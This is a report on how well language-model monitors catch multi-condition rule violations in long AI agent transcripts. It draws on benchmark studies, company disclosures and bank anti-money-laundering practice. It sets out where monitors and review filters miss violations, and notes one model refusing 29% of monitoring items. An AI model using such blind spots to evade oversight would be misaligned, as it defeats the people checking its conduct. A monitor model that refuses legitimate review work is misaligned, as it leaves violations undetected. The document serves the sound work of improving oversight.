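The two results can be compatible. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at a score of 3, and scores short clean transcripts about 1.5 and short violating ones about 4. If extra length moves both groups to 2, the monitor misses most violations, and if it moves both to 3.5, the monitor flags nearly everything. The monitor separates the groups equally badly in both cases, and the prompt probably strongly influences which error appears. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms rare, which encourages a monitor to answer "false" when in doubt, while the scoring guide in *Paranoid Monitors* encourages a middling score.

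Martin and Roger's results don't prove a loss of separation, though, because their monitors might have distinguished violating transcripts as well as before but become more reluctant to flag any. False alarms were already below 2%, so extra reluctance would barely change that rate, and yes-or-no answers would show no other sign of it. If reluctance is the cause, a company could recover some of the missed violations by lowering the cut-off for long transcripts, but this would mainly add false alarms if separation is lost. Measuring both error rates at several cut-offs and at each length would show which explanation is correct.

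Monitors also held up to very different lengths. Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its separation at around 50,000 tokens, while Opus 4.6 still caught about two-thirds of the hard MonitorBench violations behind 200,000 tokens of padding. The studies differ in models, prompts and padding as well as in rule type, so this gap doesn't establish that rules connecting several facts break down much earlier than rules about one action. The vague prompt in *Paranoid Monitors* is enough to explain much of the difference. That study is better evidence that a general request to look for suspicious behaviour works badly for cross-referenced rules than that length makes such rules impossible to check.

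### How to pad a transcript fairly

Researchers now need to pad transcripts because real violations in very long ones are rare and hard to label. GovAI says that OpenAI and Anthropic already test their offline monitors on transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, but it considers the published reporting on those tests insufficient.

Padding works best for violations like a disabled firewall, which is a violation whatever the agent does before or after. For a multi-condition rule, padding can change the correct verdict. If the added work happens to include a new approval of Northgate, the violating transcript becomes compliant. Even carefully generated filler can overlap with the test by chance, as when an automatic check in *The Oversight Gap* found test values in two filler strings. A program should therefore recompute the verdict after padding.

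Unrelated filler avoids this problem but makes the test too easy, because half a million tokens of coding work contain no other suppliers, approvals or payments for the monitor to confuse with Northgate's.

Joining transcripts also leaves a visible boundary between tasks and keeps the violation in one compact block. For the Northgate rule, a tester should insert work between the four records while keeping the two payments within 24 hours of each other. The tester can then vary either the total length or the distance between records, holding the other fixed, to find out which causes the errors. The clean partners need exactly the same padding, as in *Paranoid Monitors*, so that any general reaction to the filler affects both groups.

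No study has yet combined all of this with transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens. The main evidence at that length is about single harmful actions, and the main evidence about linked facts extends only slightly beyond 50,000 tokens.

### Newer models

Nobody has published a repeat of either study on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores are a reason to expect fewer misses on the needle test, although MRCR prompts specify what to find.

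Results from a different task suggest both models can pick out harmful material very well. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), monitors read full conversations and had to identify the exact group of messages the researchers had planted. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. These figures cover only harmful conversations, so they don't measure false alarms.

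Claude Fable 5.1 was right about all 1,779 conversations it answered but refused the other 741 (29%). Refusals are therefore not confined to small or old models like Haiku 4.5, in which Yang and colleagues found them. If a company counted each refusal as "no violation found", the monitor would miss 29% of these cases despite answering the rest correctly.

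## Evidence from written policies and from AI companies' own monitoring

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the violations and often invented the rules as well. Studies that compare model and human verdicts under real or realistic written company policies are closer to a monitor's actual job. So are the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about the monitors they run on their own agents.

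### Flags for actions that never happened

In *PROBE*, the language-model judge raised far more false alarms than correct flags. The cases came from 85 chats between a flight-booking agent and a customer, usually played by a model. They covered four policies, and the judge's precision varied widely from policy to policy.

| Policy | Severity | Precision |
|---|---|---:|
| Get explicit confirmation before booking, holding, changing or cancelling anything. | Critical | 0% |
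| Never reveal internal price tiers or fare codes. | High | 18% |
| Suggest a return ticket if the customer asks for a one-way ticket but may need to come back. | Low | 12% |
| Mention premium options when they are available. | Low | 65% |

The confirmation policy is the only one of the four that depends on the order of events. The agent breaks it by changing a booking without an earlier confirmation. But the agent rarely changed anything. In one set of 50 chats, it made 461 searches, six holds and three bookings. When the researchers replaced the judge with a program that looked for a change without an earlier confirmation, the program found no violations. The judge had probably flagged missing confirmations without checking whether the agent had done anything that needed one. A monitor that made the same mistake would flag every unapproved supplier, including those whose payments are well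 below $10,000.

Length can't explain these errors, because the customer wrote at most eight messages per chat and the judge received only the policy, the relevant part of the chat and the evidence from the tools. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for the verdict before a one-sentence explanation. Unless the model reasoned separately, it couldn't work through the conditions before answering. *PROBE* doesn't name the judge model, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

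The judge was consistent, which made it look more reliable than it was. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on 50 chats, more than 90% of its labels agreed with each other. Its agreement with people was close to what chance would produce. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge and the humans agreed on 39.6% of cases. Given how often each reported a violation, they would have agreed on 34.1% by chance, so κ is (0.396 − 0.341) ÷ 0.659, or about 0.08. The κ between the two human labellers was 0.985.

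The researchers had also used the judge's verdicts as part of the reward when they trained the model that played the customer to provoke violations. In one training run, the judge's flags under the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302, and the program confirmed none of them. A rise in flags can therefore come entirely from a monitor's mistakes. If some of the 85 chats came from customer models trained this way, they would contain more of the judge's mistakes than ordinary chats, and the judge's precision in normal use could be higher than 24%.

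### A bank's lending rules

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on documents at Erste Bank in Austria. Bank staff write loan files for colleagues to read, with headings and tables, and the files describe a customer and a loan, whereas agent transcripts record a series of actions. The study is still useful because the policies and applications are real, and bank staff had already reviewed the applications.

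Opus 4.8 first went through the 90 numbered paragraphs of the bank's lending policy and turned the relevant ones into structured rules. Voboril ran this step five times and got 34 to 36 rules each time. Of the 37 different rules produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Voboril kept the 36 that appeared in at least three runs.

The model then checked each rule against each of 11 applications in a separate call, for a total of 396 checks. Its verdicts were:

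| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---:|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

A policy exception is a departure from the rules that the bank may allow but must document. Bank staff already knew of 13 exceptions in these applications, and the model marked 11 of them. With so few cases, the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

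One of the two misses was a failed cross-reference. The new loan had no covenants (conditions a borrower must meet, such as a limit on debt), but the application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan. The model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to and didn't report that any were missing. A monitor makes much the same mistake if it treats an approval of Northfield as covering a payment to Northgate.

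In the other miss, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. Whether this is an error depends on what "compliant" means. The bank wanted the checker to list every exception, but the staff who wrote the application had disclosed this one, as the policy requires.

The model also applied some conditional rules correctly. One rule requires companies above a certain turnover to submit a long environmental and social questionnaire, and those below it to submit a shorter form. The model found the company's turnover, concluded that the company didn't need the questionnaire, and correctly reported that the shorter form was missing.

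Voboril's figures don't give a false-alarm rate or precision, because an expert examined only selected findings. Some were real problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked, and others were wrong. Voboril reports that the model tended to flag too much. The flags can't simply be counted as separate problems, because the model sometimes flagged the same problem under several related rules. The recall figure covers only the 13 known exceptions, but the model found others that nobody had marked before, such as missing collateral.

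The test also left out the rules that most resemble Northgate's. The extraction step discarded paragraphs that don't concern the contents of an application, including those about who may approve a loan and about the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to agree to a decision. To check who approved what, the model would have needed the bank's approval records as well as the loan file. Voboril also excluded the 38 other documents that the lending policy refers to, and most of the "missing information" verdicts came from references to documents that the model couldn't open.

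### When the policy doesn't settle the case

Two careful people can disagree about whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose the approver of a payment must be someone other than the requester. Tom decides to pay Northgate, and Priya both submits the request for him and approves it. Her approval counts if Tom is the requester, but if she is, the payment is a violation. The rule as written supports both readings, so a monitor that disagrees with the answer key on such a case hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

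Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of problem affects their benchmark, *AppSci-Bench*, which tests whether models can build agents for business tasks. Some of the tasks involve checking documents against a policy. For three tasks, they examined whether the official answers followed from the policy documents.

A model listed the individual rules in the documents, each with a quotation that the researchers checked against the source. A second model received these rules, the facts of a case and the official answer, and judged whether the answer followed from the rules, contradicted them or wasn't covered by them. The researchers then removed the rules that the second model had cited and repeated the test. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen rules instead. If an answer depends on the cited rules, it should no longer follow once they are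 removed, but it should still follow after the random removals.

| Task | Cases | Official answer follows from the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checking supplier invoices | 60 | 98% |
| Extracting facts from customer calls | 50 | 68% |
| Reviewing contracts | 50 | 56% |

For 22 of the 50 contracts, therefore, a monitor that applied the written policy perfectly might have had no basis for giving the official answer. Srivastava and colleagues say this is because the official answers came from an existing collection of contracts labelled by lawyers, and those labels used broader definitions than the benchmark's policies did.

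The percentages are rough. They could be too high, because the second model saw the official answer and may have found a justification for a doubtful one, or too low, because it may have overlooked a rule or worked from a faulty list of rules. The difference between invoices and contracts is large enough that a good deal of such error would not erase it. The difference is also encouraging for rules like Northgate's, because checking a payment against an agreed amount requires less interpretation than deciding what a contract clause means.

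The scores on these tasks differ in the same direction. For each task, two people each built an automated checker with an AI coding assistant's help. Both invoice checkers scored 0.99 out of 1, while the contract checkers scored 0.43 and 0.66. The contract checkers were also graded on quoting the right passage and explaining the problem, so unclear labels account for only part of the gap.

Many of the rules that decide a case aren't written down. In *AppSci-Bench*, the builder usually has to learn them by asking a simulated manager. People obtained 83% of the requirements, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, obtained 65%. When the researchers put all the requirements in the task description, the overall scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 7 to 20 points. They did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between attempts, but the gains are consistent with the finding in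 *The Oversight Gap* that monitors did much better when the prompt specified what to check.

This also affects how to read the human agreement in *PROBE*, which the paper treats as a sign that the task is well defined. Both labellers wrote the paper, so they knew what the policies were meant to achieve. Two employees given only the text might disagree about when a customer is likely to need a return ticket. They would probably still agree that an agent that changes nothing can't break the confirmation policy, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the judge's worst errors.

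Disagreement between models can help find doubtful cases. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check a single user message against a list of policies. The test set averaged 6.6 policies per message. They called a policy hard for a message if three models often disagreed about the verdict, and about 31% of the message–policy pairs were hard. Their larger model, based on Gemma4-E4B, reached an F1 of 90.0 on the easy pairs and 63.5 on the hard ones.

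However, models had also produced the reference verdicts, so some apparent errors on hard pairs may be errors in those verdicts. The scores are weak evidence about Northgate because a single message is far simpler than a transcript.

Verdicts on less obvious cases also depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared the model's verdicts on the same pairs with and without reasoning. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts and turned about 17% from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore rose by only about 6 percentage points, although about 40% of the verdicts changed. A company that compares only the overall accuracy of two monitor settings could overlook how many individual decisions differ between them.

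A fair test of a monitor should therefore use labellers who didn't write the policy, and let them answer "the policy doesn't settle this". Testers can then report those cases separately. A monitor needs a similar option. Voboril's checker could flag cases for manual review, and the contract checkers in *AppSci-Bench* could list unclear clauses separately. A programmer who turns the policy into code still has to choose one reading of any ambiguous rule, but that choice is then visible before the first payment.

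### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about how they monitor their internal agents after the fact.

OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. According to Blockchain News, it covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and the rest comes from custom or local set-ups. It also caught every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others that nobody had reported.

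Anthropic's main published figures concern constructed transcripts. In the tests described earlier, for example, its Opus 4.6 monitor with reasoning flagged 87% of the violations in an internal test set when they came after 400,000 tokens of other work. GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. Anthropic doesn't report how often that happens.

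Companies need such filters because violations are rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a violation, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million transcripts, it will flag 90 of the 100 violations and about 10,000 compliant transcripts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A filter that removes most of the false alarms makes the workload manageable, but it can also remove some of the 90 real violations.

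The share of violations that lead to action is the product of four shares:

share acted on = C × F × S × E

- C is the share of violations that occur in transcripts the monitor reads.
- F is the share of those that the monitor flags.
- S is the share of flagged violations that survive the filters and reach a person.
- E is the share of those that the person recognises and escalates.

If C is 99.9% (OpenAI's figure), F is 87% (Anthropic's figure), S is 80% and E is 90%, their product is 63%, so more than a third of violations would lead to no action. The values for S and E are invented, and those for C and F come from different companies, but the example shows why a high flag rate alone doesn't establish that a pipeline works.

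The 99.9% figure is a share of traffic, while C is a share of violations. C will be lower than 99.9% if agents in custom set-ups break rules more often than agents in standard ones.

GovAI recommends that companies publish most of the information needed for this calculation. It asks for the share of model outputs that companies monitor in each type of deployment, the share of constructed attacks that reach human review, and the share of those reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, and asks that the constructed attacks resemble real ones.

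For multi-condition rules, a company would also need to report both error rates separately for violations built from several permitted actions and for their compliant counterparts. Otherwise, it could report catching 95% of constructed attacks and still miss nearly all cases like Northgate, if most of its test transcripts contained a single dangerous command. Human review needs the same breakdown. A reviewer who receives the Northgate transcript with only the second payment highlighted may dismiss the flag, since $5,000 is a permitted amount. The monitor should send the reviewer all four records with its verdict.

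### Violations that nobody counts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use inside the company of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed before deployment. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had learned. Persistence helps such models solve hard problems, but it also gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. Companies have also begun to let outside researchers test their monitoring systems, which can expose gaps that the companies' own tests miss.

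A company can count only the violations it learns about. If its monitor finds none in a month, its agents may have followed every rule, or the monitor may have missed every violation. The company can't tell which happened by counting flags or confirmed violations.

OpenAI's comparison with employee reports partly addresses this, because it uses violations the company learned about independently of the monitor. Its strength as evidence depends first on the number of reports. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor caught all ten, the result would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. If it caught 100 out of 100, the limit would be about 3%.

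The larger problem is that employees and monitors may catch the same violations. GovAI objects that catching everything employees report is weak evidence if they report only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees report only obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious violations and a quarter of the subtle ones will have caught 100% of the reported violations but only 40% of all violations. More reports of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

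Multi-condition violations are likely to be among the subtle ones. An employee who sees the agent pay Northgate $5,000 has no reason to report it unless she also knows about the previous day's payment and Priya's change of mind. Similarly, the known exceptions at Erste Bank were only the ones that people had found.

To estimate what a monitor misses, someone has to check transcripts it did not flag, for example by reviewing a random sample, as financial firms do. But a reviewer looking for one withdrawn approval in half a million tokens of an agent's transcript could easily overlook it too. The reviewer would need a search tool, the approval records and a list of all payments to each supplier. Without these, the reviewer could miss the same violation as the monitor, and the company would count that as evidence that the monitor was right.

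## How financial firms combine rules, sampling and escalation

Long before AI agents existed, banks and brokerage firms were monitoring more activity than their staff could review. US banks must look for signs of money laundering in their customers' transactions, and brokerage firms must supervise what their employees write to customers. Both use cheap automated checks to select a small part of the activity for people to judge. Regulators inspect these systems and publish their findings when they penalise a firm, so outsiders can see how the systems work and fail.

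### Payments that matter only in total

US banks must report a customer's cash transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they total more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers avoid the report by spreading a large sum over many small deposits, which regulators call structuring.

Structuring resembles the Northgate violation because no single deposit looks wrong. A bank can find it only by adding up deposits that belong together. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of $3,000 deposits that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. (FFIEC is a council of US banking regulators.) A program can check for this pattern by keeping a running total for each customer:

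total(c, t) = sum of customer c's cash deposits in the 15 days ending on day t

It raises an alert when the total reaches $30,000. A program that looked only for daily cash above $10,000 would miss a customer who deposited $9,500 every day, a gap FFIEC warns banks about.

The bank also has to decide which deposits belong together. FFIEC mentions grouping them by customer name, tax number or the bank's own customer number. Suppose a customer makes ten $3,000 deposits and a clerk misspells her name on two of them. A program that groups by name counts $24,000 and raises no alert, while one that groups by tax number finds the full $30,000. The official rules on adding up cash transactions can also confuse banks, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify them.

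A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it suspects that the customer designed them to avoid the reporting rules. The bank can't tell a customer's purpose from the total alone, because a busy café might simply take in $3,000 of cash a day. The program therefore selects customers for review, and people decide whether to report them.

### From alert to report

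FFIEC divides the work into five components. Suppose a café owner makes those ten deposits. Her case would go through the bank like this:

1. The bank identifies unusual activity. Here, a program adds up the deposits and raises an alert. In other cases, an employee notices something odd or the police ask about a customer.
2. An analyst reviews the alert, comparing the deposits with what the bank knows about the café and its usual income. If the café ran a festival stall that month, the analyst may close the alert. If nothing explains the cash, an investigator examines the owner's other accounts and the people she deals with, then recommends whether to report her.
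3. A senior employee or a committee decides.
4. If the decision is to report, the bank files a written account of what happened and why it is suspicious. It has 30 days, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.
5. The bank keeps watching the account and reports again if the activity continues.

The 30 days start once a review has given the bank reason to suspect the activity, not when the program raises the alert.

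FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment" and asks examiners to concentrate on whether the bank's decision process is sound. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job. FFIEC also advises banks to record their reasons for filing or not filing, although its manual now refers readers to October 2025 guidance for the current position on decisions not to file.

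Escalating cases in this way lets the most experienced people spend their time on the few that need it, but each stage can discard a real violation, just as the filters in AI companies' pipelines can. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes how one bank checked for this. A machine-learning model gave each alert a risk score. People reviewed the high-risk alerts, and the system closed the low-risk ones. Staff then checked a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked the percentage closed wrongly. An AI company that filters its monitor's flags before human review could publish the same percentage for its filter.

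FFIEC also expects a bank to be able to explain its filters and thresholds, limit who can change them, and test them periodically. Someone independent should validate both the programming and its effectiveness. Under the examination procedures in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, examiners also choose customer accounts independently of the bank's alerts, read two to three months of statements, and look for unusual activity. They then check whether the bank's system found the same activity and, if it didn't, why not. This comes closer to measuring recall than counting alerts does.

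### How many alerts lead to a report

Most alerts don't lead to a report. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a large community bank in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, or roughly one report per 800 alerts. This is a single bank, and GAO notes that even its full sample of 11 banks doesn't represent the industry.

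Alerts that survive the first review and become cases are much more likely to end in a report. FinCEN assumed that 42% of these cases do, according to *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), a summary by the law firm Sidley. That percentage came from a 2018 paper by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) gives a total of 2.75 million reports for 2019, about 85% of them first reports on an activity. Dividing those first reports by 42% gives roughly 5.6 million cases, and FinCEN estimated that each took about 20 minutes to evaluate.

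These percentages do not measure precision in the sense used for monitors. When an analyst closes the café owner's alert, the program may still have added correctly and found the pattern it was designed to detect. A report records a suspicion that may prove unfounded. The percentages do not measure recall either, because nobody knows how much laundering the banks missed.

Low yields are normal when violations are rare, as in the earlier calculation for one violation in 10,000 transcripts. Suppose instead that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. It would flag 90 violating transcripts and 1,998 compliant ones, so 90 of its 2,088 flags, or 4.3%, would be correct.

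The same result follows from the odds:

odds that a flag is correct = (violating ÷ compliant transcripts) × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate) = (1 ÷ 999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 1 to 22

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall. A company can also add reviewers. In the table, flagged transcripts go to an analyst and then an investigator, each of whom is assumed to pass on 95% of the violations and 5% of the compliant transcripts they receive.

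| After this stage | Violating transcripts left | Compliant transcripts left | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Analyst | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Investigator | 81 | 5 | 94% |

Two reviews turn a very noisy monitor into a useful process, but that process misses nine more violations. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes reviewers are as likely to recognise a violation like Northgate's as an obvious one.

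Reviewing 2,088 flags at FinCEN's figure of 20 minutes each would take about 700 hours. Bank staff can work that quickly partly because they have account statements and a customer file. A 500,000-token transcript has very roughly 375,000 words and would take 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Without a short list of the relevant records, reviewing an agent transcript would take a person many times longer than reviewing a bank flag.

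### Testing just above and below a threshold

Banks choose thresholds partly by looking at cases on either side of them. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* describes above-the-line and below-the-line testing, in which a bank raises and lowers a threshold in a test system and measures what changes. Investigators can then review a sample of the cases near the threshold.

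For the $30,000 filter, a bank might sample 100 customers whose 15-day totals were between $27,000 and $30,000, and another 100 with totals between $30,000 and $33,000. If 12 customers in the lower group deserve a report, the threshold is probably too high. If nobody in the upper group does, the bank could consider raising the threshold. But even if a sample of 100 contains no reportable customers, their true share in the upper group could be as high as 3%.

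Banks group similar customers and set thresholds for each group, because a total of $30,000 is ordinary for a supermarket but unusual for a student. HKMA found that badly chosen groups produced more false alarms and could leave some serious risks unmonitored. A company could likewise set different thresholds for coding and purchasing agents, or for short and long transcripts.

U.S. Bank shows the risk of letting staff numbers determine the alert threshold. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), one of the bank's tools scored customers' activity and raised a fixed number of alerts each month for the highest scores, so whether a customer triggered an alert depended on how other customers scored. The bank also limited the number of alerts from some rule-based checks.

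The bank's own tests showed that the limits were too tight. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), staff reviewed samples of transactions from just below the limits, and in the year before November 2011 an average of 50% of those transactions led to a report. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012, when it had only about 30 investigators. FinCEN found that it kept the limits because they allowed it to employ fewer people. FFIEC's procedures advise against setting the number of alerts solely to match existing staff.

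Another rule blocked new alerts from the rule-based checks on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A review of three of the checks found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. When the bank later re-examined transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on activity it had missed because alerts had been suppressed. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million.

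The bank did not have an independent person validate the system, despite repeated recommendations from its regulator. The employee who managed the software prepared the validations and had a colleague review them. An AI company would have the same problem if the team that wrote a monitor's prompt also designed all the tests for it.

Sampling below the line works for language-model monitors that give scores. If a monitor raises an alarm at 7 out of 10, reviewers can read some of the transcripts that scored 5 or 6 to find violations it only partly detected. This helps much less with cross-references. A monitor that misses Priya's withdrawal may treat the payment as properly approved and score the transcript 0, so reviewers who read only the near misses would never see it.

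### Activity that never enters the system

Threshold tests also can't catch activity that the monitor doesn't receive. In October 2024, TD Bank, then the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* reports that the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties under its plea agreement.

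If suspicious activity had been spread evenly over the transaction volume, even a perfect monitor would have found at most 8% of it. Measuring the monitor's error rates on the transactions it received would not have revealed the problem.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how the gap persisted. TD Bank neither admits nor denies the order's findings beyond those in its plea agreements. Much of the unmonitored activity went through ACH, the network that carries most US wage and automatic bill payments. TD Bank's system lacked the transaction codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments. Employees proposed a check for these payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly reported that no such monitoring existed. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the system monitored only international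 ACH payments, a small part of the total.

FinCEN says the false entries occurred because the bank did not check which transaction types reached the system. In a test covering five and a half months, the replacement system would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one.

Other transactions reached the system but had almost no chance of triggering an alert. TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with checks designed for wire transfers. One check could trigger an alert only when an account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days. Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could reach the threshold only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days.

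HKMA's review used two kinds of test that can find such faults. A data lineage test traces records from the systems that create them to the monitoring system to see whether any data is lost on the way. A functional test rebuilds each check from its written specification, runs it on the same data and compares its alerts with those from the original. Most of the checks HKMA tested this way worked as intended.

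A company could similarly test its agents' monitor by making a harmless call with every tool and confirming that the call and its result appear in the monitor's input. Some omissions will be deliberate, like the tool results that Anthropic kept from auto mode's monitor, so the company should list what it leaves out and which rules depend on that information.

### Word lists and random samples

Emails are closer to agent transcripts than bank transactions are. US brokerage firms once had to review all their salespeople's correspondence about securities transactions, but the growth of email made that impractical, and in 1998 regulators allowed firms to design their own review procedures. FINRA, which oversees these firms, explains two ways to choose messages for review in *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007).

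The first is a list of words and phrases that may indicate a problem. Firms should keep the list secret, update it, and include the jargon of their business. They should also exclude standard disclaimers from the search, because a footer with the words "firm does not guarantee" would otherwise produce a match in every email. A firm doesn't have to review every match, but it should record why it thinks reviewing fewer is enough.

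The second is a random sample. FINRA sets no minimum percentage and lets firms vary the rate by branch or by person, for example by reading more messages from an employee with a disciplinary record. The sample can contain problems that nobody thought to put on a list.

FINRA recommends that firms consider combining methods, because each has weaknesses. Word-list searches don't work on encrypted files or text inside images, and an employee can avoid the listed words. They also miss unexpected wording, such as Priya's "hold off on the Leeds people for now". A language model can recognise that this may be a withdrawal, but it would still need to link "the Leeds people" to Northgate.

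Sampling single records at random is a poor way to find violations that depend on several records. If a firm reviews 5% of its records at random, the chance that all four Northgate records are in the sample is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Even then, the four records might go to different reviewers. For multi-condition rules, a company should instead choose payments at random and give the reviewer every record about each payment's supplier.

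FINRA also expects evidence that someone did the review. The record should identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. People who review messages for a supervisor need a procedure for escalating problems. Employees may not review their own messages unless the firm is so small that nobody else can do it.

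### How large a random sample must be

If a share p of transcripts contain violations, a random sample of n transcripts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one violation. A firm that wants a 95% chance needs to sample 299 transcripts if p is 1%, and 2,995 if p is 0.1%.

These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every violation in the transcripts they review. If they recognise only half, they need 598 transcripts instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding a violation that occurs in 1% of cases.

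If reviewers find no violations in a sample of 299 transcripts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its transcripts contain a violation that its reviewers would recognise. Among 100,000 transcripts, almost 1,000 could still contain such a violation.

Measuring what a good monitor misses is harder still. In the earlier example, the monitor left 97,912 transcripts unflagged, and only ten contained a violation. Reviewers would have to read about 25,000 of the unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

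A simple program can make this manageable. Suppose all ten missed violations concern the Northgate rule, which applies only when payments to one supplier total more than $10,000 within 24 hours. If the payment records are complete, a program can find every unflagged transcript with such a total, and all ten violations must be among them. If there are 500 such transcripts, a random sample of 130 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The program reduces the sample from 25,000 to 130 using only the payment records.

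The program must select transcripts using a condition that every violation meets. If it selected only transcripts containing the word "withdraw", it would leave out violations that don't use the word, which a monitor is also likely to miss, and the sample would overstate the monitor's recall.

### What US guidance leaves out

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced most of their guidance on managing errors in banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It recommends that banks validate their models, compare the outputs with real outcomes, and have independent experts challenge them. The guidance is not binding, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

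The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so it would not cover a program that compares a 15-day total with a limit written into company policy. Whether it would cover the program is less clear if the bank chose the limit by statistical analysis.

A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. If a bank used a language model to label events and a program to check the rule, the guidance might cover neither part. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, notes that the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, and that the new guidance retired a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

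The FFIEC manual still calls for independent validation of systems that monitor for suspicious activity, whatever technology they use. But neither document specifies what recall or false-alarm rate a monitor should have, so an AI company can't adopt an accuracy standard from US banking.

### What carries over to agent transcripts

Banks' automated checks depend on structured records, with amounts, dates and account numbers in fixed fields. Parts of an agent's transcript are structured too. A payment call names the supplier and the amount, so a program can add up Northgate's payments as a bank adds up deposits, if the transcript also records the time. Approvals and withdrawals of approval are more likely to appear in emails or chat messages. Checking these is more like what brokerage firms do, but their word lists and small samples are weak ways to check whether an approval is still in force.

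The methods for finding errors transfer better than the automated checks. Tracing data into the monitor, reviewing cases that nobody flagged and independent testing all work for text as well as for numbers. Financial firms have used these methods for years, but their experience is not evidence of low error rates. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report all potentially illicit transactions, and the failures at U.S. Bank and TD Bank lasted for years.

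False alarms also have different consequences when a monitor blocks actions than when it flags them for later review. When a bank's program flags the café owner, her deposits still go through and an analyst spends some time on the alert. A blocking monitor with the same yield would stop hundreds of legitimate payments for each one that deserved attention. So the low yields that banks tolerate are relevant only to reviews after the fact.

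Companies have one advantage over banks because they control the tools that produce the records. A bank can't make its customers explain their deposits in advance, but a company can program its payment tool to refuse any payment over the limit that lacks an approval number, and to record the approver, the supplier and the time. If approvals also have to be withdrawn through that system, a program can check whether an approval still stands, and nobody has to find Priya's message in half a million tokens of text.

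## How a program can check the rule while a language model labels events

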